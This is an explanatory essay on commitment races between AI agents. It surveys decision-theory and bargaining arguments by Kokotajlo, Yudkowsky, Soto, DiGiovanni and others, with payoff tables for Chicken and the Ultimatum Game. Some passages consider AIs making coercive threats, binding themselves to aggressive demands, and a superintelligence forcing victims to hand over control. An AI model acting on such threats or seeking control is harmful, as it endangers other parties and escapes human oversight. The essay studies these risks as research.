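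Agents' control over what they learn creates a further danger. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will learn of it and adjust. Alice can discourage him by closing her information channel until her own program is in place, which gives her the advantage of Schelling's unreachable bargainer. But Bob may do the same for the same reason, and neither would then find out if their commitments were incompatible. In an addition from late June, DiGiovanni notes that a program may also respond to whether the other agent verified it before locking in its own, so Alice's program could treat Bob differently if he committed without checking it.

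DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. The model also leaves out choices by the AIs' developers. But he does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other before *T*, or that they reach a Nash equilibrium. The accuracy of these beliefs matters a great deal in the race table, where the same incentives lead to a crash 0.3 per cent of the time if beliefs are accurate and every time if both sides put *p* at 2 per cent.

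Incompatible commitments need not lead to total loss. A commenter on the model imagines two AIs that each commit to getting 51 per cent of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both start with 50 per cent, each punishment triggers further punishment until both have 47. Together they lose 6 per cent of the resource, far less than they would lose in a war. The harm from a race therefore depends on how often the agents' demands clash and on what they have committed to do when that happens.

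### How an AI could bind itself

People make threats and demands, but destructive fights are fairly rare in most human societies. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might differ. People can rarely commit themselves for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. Other agents that could inspect or predict the code would have good reason to believe the commitment. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human, and some may not think they live among powerful agents who would later punish weakness. He adds that people do fight terrible wars, especially where no higher authority governs them, so matching the human record would not be good enough.

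It is less clear whether AIs will find it easier to make credible commitments. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how they might do so in a world where several powerful AIs coexist and none can dominate the rest. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behavior that it has itself. She looks for mechanisms that work for many kinds of commitment, don't depend on a particular AI design, and are worth the resources they require, but none of the candidates clearly has all three properties.

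| Mechanism | How it could make a commitment credible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent code | Other agents or a trusted third party inspect how the AI makes decisions | AIs may be as opaque as human brains |
| Arbitrator | A much more powerful system checks whether an AI means what it says | Running it may cost more than the resulting deals are worth |
| Network of trust | Agents that understand each other vouch for one another to third parties | The necessary links may not exist |
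| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds to events in a predictable way | It copes badly with complex deals and unforeseen events |
| Delegation | An AI sends a delegate whose goals differ from its own | The delegate may be as hard to read as the AI that sent it |
| Repeated dealings | An AI that breaks its word loses future opportunities | An AI may behave honestly only until the stakes are high enough |

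Early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have elegant designs and be able to read each other's source code. Leskelä thinks this fits poorly with systems produced by large-scale training, whose workings even their makers struggle to interpret. AIs trained separately, by different methods, might be worse than humans at showing each other that they are honest, because they lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to living together. Inspection also has a basic loophole, because an AI could set something in motion in the outside world before making itself transparent.

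An arbitrator would face the same opacity. Leskelä illustrates how hard the task could be with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped their connections and spent years trying to emulate the animal, but they still don't understand most of how it works. An arbitrator would probably have to judge an AI partly by its history and by small inconsistencies in its behavior. Leskelä suggests that several AIs could build the arbitrator together so that none of them could secretly bias it.

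A network of trust might take less effort. Suppose agent A can trust B because they share many components, and B can trust C because they have a long history together. A and C can then verify their agreements through B, even though they can't inspect each other directly. But this would make commitment easy between some pairs of agents and hard between others, so AIs might not all enter a commitment race on equal terms.

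There is some experimental evidence that delegation helps people bargain. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran a bargaining experiment in which one side acted through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that whichever side sent the delegate benefited. An AI that could train a delegate for a single negotiation, and let the other side observe the training, might benefit in the same way. Leskelä doubts that one negotiation can be cleanly separated from everything else, because someone still has to enforce the result, which may require a more capable and less transparent agent.

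She draws two conclusions that bear on commitment races. The first is that AIs may gain the ability to commit late. Early AIs could be superhuman in many respects but poor at making credible commitments, and their successors might improve by redesigning themselves to be transparent. If so, the most dangerous period for commitments might come after AIs have had more time to understand bargaining.

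The other is that cooperative commitments may be easier to make than threats. If verifying a commitment takes work from both sides, two parties who want a deal will do the work, but the target of a threat can refuse. A kidnapper also cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception. They suit destructive threats because anyone who sees one can tell how it works, but they are too crude for a complicated trade.

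These doubts weaken Kokotajlo's case but don't refute it, because an AI can bind itself without making its whole mind legible. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit, and DiGiovanni mentions fine-tuning, better interpretability tools and software that separates an AI's demands from its rules for renegotiating them. An AI might also make a commitment that binds it without convincing anyone. Such a commitment wouldn't deter others, so an AI would gain nothing by making one knowingly, but it might make one because it overestimated how credible it was to others. In the race table, it would then bear the downside of committing, while the other driver would have no reason to respond.

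### Economic models of incompatible demands

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. In Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each bargainer decides whether to stand firm or to back down and accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a penalty, which each bargainer learns only after making a demand and which the other cannot see. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports Crawford's main finding that when a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. This is plausibly because a bargainer who will probably face only a small penalty for backing down has little to lose by starting with a tough demand.

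Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model predicts conflict more starkly. Each attempt to commit slightly reduces the bargainer's payoff and succeeds with probability *q*. The model rules out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats this with the remaining strategies. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side or the other gets everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If attempts can fail, only one outcome remains, and its probability of conflict is *q*². That is 25 per cent if attempts succeed half the time and 81 per cent if they succeed nine times in ten.

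These bargainers probably fight so much more often than the drivers in the race table because conflict does them less harm. Mistaken priors cannot explain the difference, since the bargainers understand each other's incentives perfectly well. In a typical bargaining model, parties that fail to agree lose only the deal, which is no worse than conceding everything. If crashing in the race table had a payoff of −1, the same as giving way to a committed driver, committing would be better than waiting for any *p* below 1, and accurate beliefs would no longer restrain anyone. Well-informed AIs might therefore deadlock often when little is at stake beyond the deal itself, and seldom when failure means war. Mistakes about the other side would account for more of the danger in the second case.

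Conflict also depends on whether commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and a bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, then reach a deal. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. A successor AI with permanent instructions would lack this way out of a standoff.

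More parties can make matters worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can each declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some share. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes part of the gains. There are also efficient equilibria, but only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient. A group of powerful AIs would resemble the unanimous case if any one of them could block an agreement.

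Other models are more reassuring. Chlaß and Miettinen describe models in which bargainers reach an efficient deal because each side knows how much the other would lose by backing down and decides for itself whether to back down. Commitments in these models typically affect only how the parties divide the gains. When commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, any equilibrium of the original game is still a possible outcome of the game with commitments. So the power to commit does not by itself make conflict unavoidable, although it may add bad equilibria to the good ones.

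People also behave less aggressively than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer offered a division and a responder could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding and visible commitment to reject anything below a certain amount. A selfish responder should have committed to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2, but most committed to roughly half or slightly more. When both sides could commit at the same time, the commitments clustered even more tightly around an equal split. In late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version with commitments, while rejections remained common in the version without them.

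This is encouraging evidence about commitments, but it came from people who shared a sense of what was fair and who played repeatedly with different strangers. In the paper's interpretation, reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the results. Efficiency was high after participants had some time to learn. Two AIs with different ideas of fairness, each making a permanent commitment before its first serious negotiation, would have neither advantage.

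### Does competition favor updateless agents?

Even if no AI chose to race, competition might spread the disposition to commit. Agents that give way to every commitment they learn of may keep losing resources to agents that don't. Markets could exert similar pressure, because if customers prefer assistants that get better deals, developers have a reason to make their assistants' commitments more credible. PromptRiskDB's *Commitment*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, quotes a warning that variety among AI assistants could lead to an "arms race" in the commitments they can make and carry out.

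Selection could also work the other way. Soto compares an updateless agent with a gambler who maximizes expected wealth. Suppose the gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands in his favor 60 per cent of the time. He maximizes his expected wealth by staking everything on every toss. After ten tosses his expected wealth is about six times what he started with, but he has a 99.4 per cent chance of having lost it all. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, stakes only a fifth of his money each time. If he wins six of the ten tosses, he ends up about 22 per cent richer, and he can always keep playing.

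An agent that commits to daring because, under its prior, others will probably yield is betting more like the first gambler. It does very well if it is right and terribly if it is wrong. An updateful agent may often get the worse deal, but it can avoid a crash by responding to what the other side has done. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, because their priors may trap them in bad policies and because agents with different priors may fail to coordinate.

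The race table supports parts of both views. If selection favors whichever type has the higher average payoff, agents that commit spread when they make up less than 1/19 of the population and decline when they make up more, so neither type drives out the other. But average payoffs can be misleading if a crash destroys the agents involved. At a 1/19 share, where both types have the same average payoff, an agent that always commits has about a one in three chance of surviving 20 encounters, while an agent that always waits never crashes. Selection for survival would then favor waiting, unless repeated concessions left the agents that wait with too few resources to survive.

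It is unclear how this would apply to AI. Soto distinguishes the training of a single AI from interactions among many AIs on Earth or over much greater distances, and does not claim to know which disposition would win in any of these cases. The outcome could also depend on accidents of training. For example, if developers trained AIs to negotiate against partners that nearly always backed down, training would reward early commitment, and the resulting AIs would be badly prepared to negotiate with each other.

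## The case that capable agents would not race

Yudkowsky thinks capable agents would give each other no reason to commit early. In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, he wrote that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. Kokotajlo's consequentialists are such agents because they give in to any credible commitment they learn of. An agent could instead respond to a demand according to how fair it is, regardless of when it was made. If enough agents did this, committing first would gain nothing and the race would never start.

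Yudkowsky says he began work on timeless decision theory because he doubted that two fully rational agents who understood each other could do no better than defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He is equally suspicious of the idea that two such agents dividing $10 would let whichever moved first take $9.

### Refusing unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a division of $10, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference page last updated in 2016, points out that a responder following CDT or EDT will accept $1, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. If an updateless responder instead has a policy of rejecting anything below $9, a CDT or EDT proposer that can predict this will offer $9. But two updateless agents can each try this on the other, and neither has an obvious way to be first.

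An agent could protect itself by ignoring all threats. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered this by imagining people who cannot hide their dispositions from each other. Someone known to carry out every threat could enslave others by threatening mutual destruction. A potential victim could prevent this by becoming known as someone who ignores threats, since threatening them would gain nothing. But this could go wrong if the threatener forgets that his victim has changed. In Parfit's example, he threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, and does so when the victim refuses. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to act on it in that case.

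Refusing every unfair offer would also mean losing the whole deal over a small, honest disagreement about what is fair. As Yudkowsky notes, two agents who put the fair share at $5 and $4.99 would end up with nothing.

Three years earlier, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had proposed a more flexible principle, under which an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own. In the paper's example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14. But if the other side sincerely thinks it would be fair for the agent to get 11 and itself 13, the agent can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other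 side 11. Both get more than 8, and the other side gains nothing from its different idea of fairness because it still gets less than the 12 it would get from an equal split.

*Ultimatum Game* turns this principle into a rule about probabilities. A responder who thinks $5 is fair always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 whatever it offered. The exponent makes acceptance slightly less likely, so the proposer does a little worse as its offers become less fair.

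| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The responder accepts the $4 offer with a probability of just under 5/6. Yudkowsky rounds this to 83 per cent, which gives expected gains of $4.98 for the proposer and $3.32 for the responder.

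In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to commitments. If a responder commits to rejecting anything below $6, he would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the responder would again expect slightly less than $5. Committing earlier does not help the responder, and neither does becoming a simple machine that cannot reconsider, because if people gave in to such machines, agents would turn themselves into them. Yudkowsky makes an exception for things that nobody designed, so a farmer should not turn down a harvest just because the field has yielded an unfair amount.

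People seem to draw a similar distinction. In experiments Yudkowsky cites, responders were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew the experimenter had barred the proposer from offering more.

### The rule in Chicken

The same idea applies to the earlier Chicken payoffs. Suppose both drivers think it would be fair to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. If Column commits to daring, Row can dare with a probability slightly above 5 per cent and otherwise swerve. Column then expects slightly less than −0.5, so it would have done better to wait. If Column commits anyway, Row expects about −1.45 under this policy, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −10 if it always dared.

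The rule is worth using only if enough opponents take Row's policy into account. Suppose some opponents would commit against a driver who always swerves but agree to a coin toss with a driver who uses the rule, while the rest commit whatever Row does. Row does better with the rule than by always swerving if more than 9 in 19 opponents, or about 47 per cent, are of the first kind. If Row always dared against committed opponents, it would need more than 18 in 19, or about 95 per cent, so giving in most of the time makes resistance much less risky.

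The rule works less well against an opponent with little to lose. If Column lost only 1 in a crash while Row still lost 10, Row would have to dare slightly more than half the time to remove Column's gain. If Column committed anyway, Row's expected payoff would then be about −5.5.

### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The rule makes some deals fail even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose a proposer sincerely thinks that 60:40 is fair and offers $4. A responder who thinks that 50:50 is fair will reject the offer slightly more than one time in six. If the responder proposed 50:50 instead, the original proposer, applying the rule with its own standard, would accept slightly less than four times in five. Both sides are using the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't determine which standard is right. The failure rate rises with the size of the disagreement. If the proposer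 thinks 80:20 is fair, about three deals in eight fail.

Yudkowsky accepts some waste to create good incentives. He suggested the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and remove agents' incentive to lie about what they want.

The parties can waste less if they are able to destroy part of the prize. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share, so that no deal fails. In the 60:40 dispute, the proposer would get $5, the responder would get $4, and they would destroy the remaining dollar. But a side loses nothing by claiming too much under this scheme, so it could reduce the other's share out of spite. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making each excessive claim slightly costly.

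People punish unfair offers much more harshly than Yudkowsky's rule would. In figures quoted in *Ultimatum Game*, responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers. A proposer could expect $4.74 from offering $4 but only $1.80 from offering $1. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may make sense if some people give in easily. Suppose most responders accept $3 offers 70 per cent of the time, but a softer group accepts them 90 per cent of the time. Proposers can then expect $4.90 from offering $3 to the first group and $6.30 from offering it to the second. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, proposers do better by offering $3 than $5, and the other responders have to refuse more often to deter such offers.

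### Two standards of a fair deal

In Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that end up at war, one AI punishes anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other does the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions come from economics and start from what each side would get without a deal.

The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each side's maximum gain, which is the most it could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than with no deal. It is the best deal in which the two sides' gains are in the same proportion as their maximum gains.

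Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units of computing power to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice values each unit she gets at 1. Bob values each of his first 50 units at 1 and has no use for more.

| Solution | Alice gets | Bob gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | The product of their gains, 2,500, is the highest possible |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | Alice could gain at most 100 and Bob at most 50, a ratio of 2 to 1 |

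Both divisions are defensible. Bob can argue that it doesn't matter that he couldn't use more than 50 units, since he isn't asking for more. Alice can reply that an equal split gives Bob everything he could want but gives her only half.

If Alice demands 66.7 units and Bob demands 50, each will see the other as a bully. If both have committed to punishing bullies severely, they will fight. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob would accept Alice's demand slightly less than three times in four, and Alice would accept Bob's slightly less than two times in three. They could refuse less often if a breakdown did more harm to the side making the demand. If it led to a war in which Alice lost 100 units, for example, Bob would need to refuse only about one time in ten to remove her gain. The rule greatly reduces the danger in Kokotajlo's example, but some risk of war remains even though both AIs are sincere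 and follow the rule.

### Can agents count on each other to use the rule?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that a policy of this kind solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if those that don't will choose their own policies in response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible.

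The first would hold if capable agents all came to reason about bargaining in the same way. DiGiovanni expects agents to converge like this on many problems, because some methods work better than others. But the best way to bargain depends on the other party. AIs that have dealt with different counterparts, or have different priors about the ones they will meet, may settle on different methods. Even two AIs with the same decision theory might model a negotiation differently or pay attention to different evidence. AIs might also face high-stakes bargaining long before they are as capable as they could become.

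The second assumption treats the two sides differently for no clear reason. An agent using Yudkowsky's rule doesn't let the other side's commitment determine its policy, because that would leave it open to exploitation. The other side may reason the same way and make a large demand unconditionally because it expects most agents to comply. Such a demand can be a good bet ex ante even if it leads to a conflict both sides regret.

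DiGiovanni also thinks the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma can be misleading. Players in that game can escape mutual defection if each commits to cooperating when the other does. In Chicken and the Ultimatum Game, the players disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to aim for, and becoming more capable does not obviously help them agree.

He finds another problem with a procedure from Yudkowsky's 2013 post. In the procedure, each side makes a series of offers that become worse for both until the two sides meet. Suppose an AI called Clippy doesn't much mind fighting and is confident that another AI, Friendly, will back down rather than fight. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that disagreement no longer leads to a damaging fight, and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly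 would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

Despite these objections, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He notes that fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. He has also worked on safeguards, called safe Pareto improvements, that could limit the damage when demands are incompatible.

### From one game to a decision theory

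Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, replied to Yudkowsky that he was less sure a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even one stated as informally as UDT 1.1. He thought agents might try to win races as cleverly as possible, or combine racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

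A general theory would have to fill several large gaps in the rule. The rule takes the fair division as given, and an agent needs to know the other side's payoffs to calculate how often to refuse. The agent must also tell a demand from a fact of nature, which is easy with a field of grain but may be hard with a simple machine of unknown origin. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) set out to formalize and generalize the 2013 principle, but it also takes ideas of fairness as given, since it assigns each player a set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

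### Does greater intelligence help?

Optimists often argue that superintelligent AIs would surely find a way to avoid pointless conflict. Soto replied to Yudkowsky that this holds only for tasks that don't get harder as the agents improve. An AI that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks efficient bargaining is more like playing against a copy. As both sides become more intelligent, they find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. Coordination might improve faster than trickery, but Soto considers this an extra assumption that needs defending.

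He gave an example of how a clever opponent might respond to Yudkowsky's rule, which penalizes agents for demanding too much. The opponent could instead penalize agents for their ideas of fairness, more harshly the further those ideas were from its own. An agent that adjusted to this policy would adopt the opponent's standard.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward each other for being more sophisticated. Against an opponent that tried to win this way, he would refuse anything less than $9. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would. Refusing leaves both sides worse off, and other agents may not share the idea of fairness that nobody should profit by out-thinking others. Yudkowsky also maintains that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, but even if he is right, two agents' standards of fairness could still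 differ.

Kokotajlo accepted much of Yudkowsky's position. He thought agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build would be like that. Most experts, if asked what rationality is, would describe CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which are consequentialist in his sense. An AI might adopt such a theory early and already be caught in a race by the time it could change.

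Kokotajlo later gave more reasons for optimism. Agents that understand commitment races have a reason to stop being pure consequentialists, since such agents are easy to exploit. Few agents would start out that way unless someone built them to, and most would probably have acquired some defenses against exploitation through evolution or learning. Those defenses give other agents less reason to make aggressive commitments. Such commitments work if most agents yield, but against agents that resist, they waste resources and start fights, and other agents may join forces against the aggressor. Kokotajlo expected AIs to handle these problems better than people do, but he still considered the risk unacceptably high.

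Dai was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats and AIs that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare where governments function. Dai replied that human exploiters are limited by the need to keep their victims alive and working, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI with the superintelligence's goals and hand over control.

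### A proposed solution and its flaw

In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to commit in a hurry. In the post's scenario, agents learn about each other's commitments by running simulations. Each agent should commit before it simulates the other, but it can think for a long time before committing. Two capable agents would use that time to work out what the other was likely to accept, and each would commit to demanding about half. If their demands overlapped slightly, they would lose only a little, as with the two AIs described earlier that each demand 51 per cent.

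The post also considered "rocks with ultimatums", agents so simple that nobody can negotiate with them. Anyone who learned about such a rock before committing would give in to it. But the post argued that a powerful agent could not profit by turning itself into one, because others could refuse to learn about it until they had made their own commitments.

The author soon had doubts, and in a note dated 13 April gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The solution depended on agents being able to choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April, the author announced a potentially fatal flaw.

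The flaw is that a capable agent might make an exception to its policy of resisting ultimatums and yield to any rock that committed before it could have known about the exception. This would avoid pointless fights without encouraging anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes anyone influenced by it. But if all capable agents made this exception, an agent that committed without knowing about it would get whatever it demanded. In the Chicken example, the exception raises Row's payoff against such an opponent from −1.45 to −1, and the opponent's from slightly below −0.5 to 0. Agents that commit without thinking would then do best, and the race could begin again.

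A commenter argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to create it. If unfair agents often hid behind rocks, others would learn to suspect and refuse every rock. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but the explanation requires an agent's refusal to influence others that are too simple to simulate that agent. That might be possible if complex minds make decisions partly through simple procedures that simpler minds can anticipate. The author became less certain that races would end fairly, but still thought the penalty scheme could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

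### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test some of these claims by training AIs separately and having them bargain in games where reasonable standards of fairness conflict, as with Alice and Bob's computing power. If the AIs' demands became more compatible as both sides grew more capable, this would support Yudkowsky's view over Soto's. Both sides would need to improve together, since an AI that gets better results against a weaker opponent may only have become better at exploiting it.

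They could also test whether AIs make fewer aggressive commitments when they know the other side resists unfair demands. This would help show whether enough opponents respond to make resistance worthwhile. In the Chicken example, at least 47 per cent must respond. The answer might differ for AIs with little to lose from conflict, and results from current systems might not apply to much more capable ones.

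If someone derived both the rule and its standard of fairness from principles that capable agents would accept regardless of their priors, that would answer Dai's doubt and most of DiGiovanni's objections. A proof that no such principles exist would mean the rule is only a convention, which protects an agent only if enough others follow it or respond to it. Kokotajlo's concern about timing would remain in either case, because an AI could commit itself before learning the theory.

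## Whether an agent can keep learning and keep the benefits of commitment

An agent that acts on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but other agents can exploit the way it responds. Soto's 2024 essay argues that no decision theory removes this trade-off. Many theories fall between full updatelessness and full updatefulness, updating on some kinds of information but not others. The dispute is about whether an agent can determine which kinds are safe to update on.

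### Learning everything and deciding later what to use

Soto argues that an agent can't get the benefits of both learning and commitment by learning everything it can and then deciding which information to act on. If the agent's way of deciding depends on what it has learned, others can predict and exploit it. Otherwise, the agent has fixed its choice in advance, as an updateless agent does.

The predictor exploits the updateful Alice in this way because it dares only when it expects her to swerve. Suppose she can recognize crazy drivers, who dare whatever her policy is, by how they steer beforehand. She could then swerve for them and dare against everyone else. If 2 per cent of drivers are crazy, this raises her expected utility from −0.2, which she gets by always daring, to −0.02. But the other drivers now have a reason to imitate crazy ones. If a fraction *q* of them can do this perfectly,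 Alice gets −0.02 − 0.98*q*, which is worse than always daring once *q* is above about 18 per cent. She has to choose her policy before she knows *q*, so her prior determines whether she uses the information about steering. Another driver with a different prior might choose a different policy, which might be incompatible with hers.

Soto describes a special case that avoids the problem. If an agent knew that a fact would be useful only for answering a quiz show question, it could commit to looking the fact up for the quiz and then forgetting it. But agents rarely know in advance where information will help them and where it will hurt them.

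Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because whatever such an agent learns, it reacts as its past self would have wanted. The only exception he allowed was an opponent that punishes the agent just for knowing something, and he thought the opponent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as scared to learn was a simplification for lay readers. On his view, the agent decides in advance whether its acts will depend on a piece of information, and it can get this decision wrong. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that agents need not stay ignorant, but it doesn't establish that they will use the right information.

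A commenter suggested designing software that no information could harm. Soto answered that only a completely updateless agent has this guarantee, and that such an agent has to rely on its original prior forever. The prior can allow for leaving a lot out, but Soto expects that any agent fixing its prior for good would do so long before it knew enough to make permanent commitments.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

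Agents can also be uncertain about things that follow from what they already know, such as a distant digit of pi. This is called logical uncertainty. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in Nesov's thought experiment with the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and the $10,000 prize is available if it is odd.

When an outcome depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin flip, it is less clear that there is another branch worth making a sacrifice for. Unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit could not have been different, and an agent with enough computing power would never have been uncertain about it.

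*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying anyway. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face this game, using the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI receives whatever the program wins. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If both are equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the AI should write a program that pays, even though the program may know by then that the digit is even. This extends the self-modification argument from coins to mathematics.

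A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* questions whether the game is well defined. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor asks what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. There may be no answer, because an agent that checked would have found it was odd. The game is well defined if the agent takes the predictor's word without checking, since the predictor can then run the agent's code with the false statement as input.

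Attempts to build a prior over mathematics have met a similar obstacle. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers scoring each complete but possibly inconsistent theory by the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. A statement then gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. The problem arises when the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

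*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes another approach, which uses algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One part of the agent worked out logical facts and another chose a policy. The attempt failed because the agent was updateless about which logical theory was true, but not about the results of computations. These are different because two theories of arithmetic can disagree on a question that their shared axioms leave open and still agree on every digit of pi.

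Logical uncertainty matters in bargaining because an opponent's decision may be the result of a computation. If Alice knows Bob's program, she can in principle work out whether he will dare, just as she could work out a digit of pi. If she concludes that he will, she faces the same choice as if she had seen him dare. Even rough reasoning can put her at a disadvantage. For example, a few minutes' thought might raise her estimate of the chance that Bob will dare from 2 to 6 per cent, and so change her best act from daring to swerving. Bob gains from her thinking if he can predict this.

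One commenter doubted that updateless agents could race at all, since each only discovers what its program was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows what it will choose until it finishes reasoning. Each may believe that settling on an aggressive choice early makes the other more likely to yield, and may therefore stop thinking.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

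Another participant in the discussion of Soto's essay proposed a compromise in which agents update on everything they calculate but remain updateless about what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the prediction problems likely to come up in practice. But it would refuse to pay in the pi version of counterfactual mugging. The participant accepted this loss and suggested that an agent expecting many such games could bind itself beforehand, for example by building another agent.

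Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's criticism of the distinction between truths of logic and truths of fact. The participant thought that a designer could define the line by giving the agent a prior over possible universes and a channel for observations, and counting everything it calculates internally as computation. This may work for a single machine, but it would have odd results in bargaining. Alice would ignore Bob's commitment if she observed it, but give way if she predicted it by simulating him.

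Soto's main objection was that other agents might keep exploiting what their opponents calculate. If he were sure that everyone else had stopped, he would happily stop too. But AIs may start with different priors, and some may commit before the group has had time to converge on a norm against it. Binding oneself beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the agent has to choose what to commit to before it has done much thinking.

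However, an agent can't avoid some updating on computations. An agent that acts after ten yes-or-no observations could be in any of 1,024 situations. If it has two possible acts in each, it has 2^1024 policies to choose from, a number with 309 digits. It can't compare them all, so it has to calculate which ones look promising, and it has no advance plan for responding to the results of those calculations. Planning for those results too would make the plan longer and require still more calculation. An agent could still decline to act on particular calculations about its opponents, but it would again have to decide which ones to ignore.

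### A mugging that never ends

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, raised a different worry, that an updateless agent may never learn from its experience. He defended a proposal by Macé and colleagues to let an agent revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence, for example after thinking of new possibilities.

In Demski's first example, the predictor asks for $100 and the agent pays. A week later the predictor returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values each dollar equally, and discounts the future so that the totals are finite.

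The prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so paying each week has an expected value of $4,950 before the flip, and UDT recommends paying forever. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch it knows is not real. Demski expects readers to become less comfortable with this as the weeks go by, and even less comfortable if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

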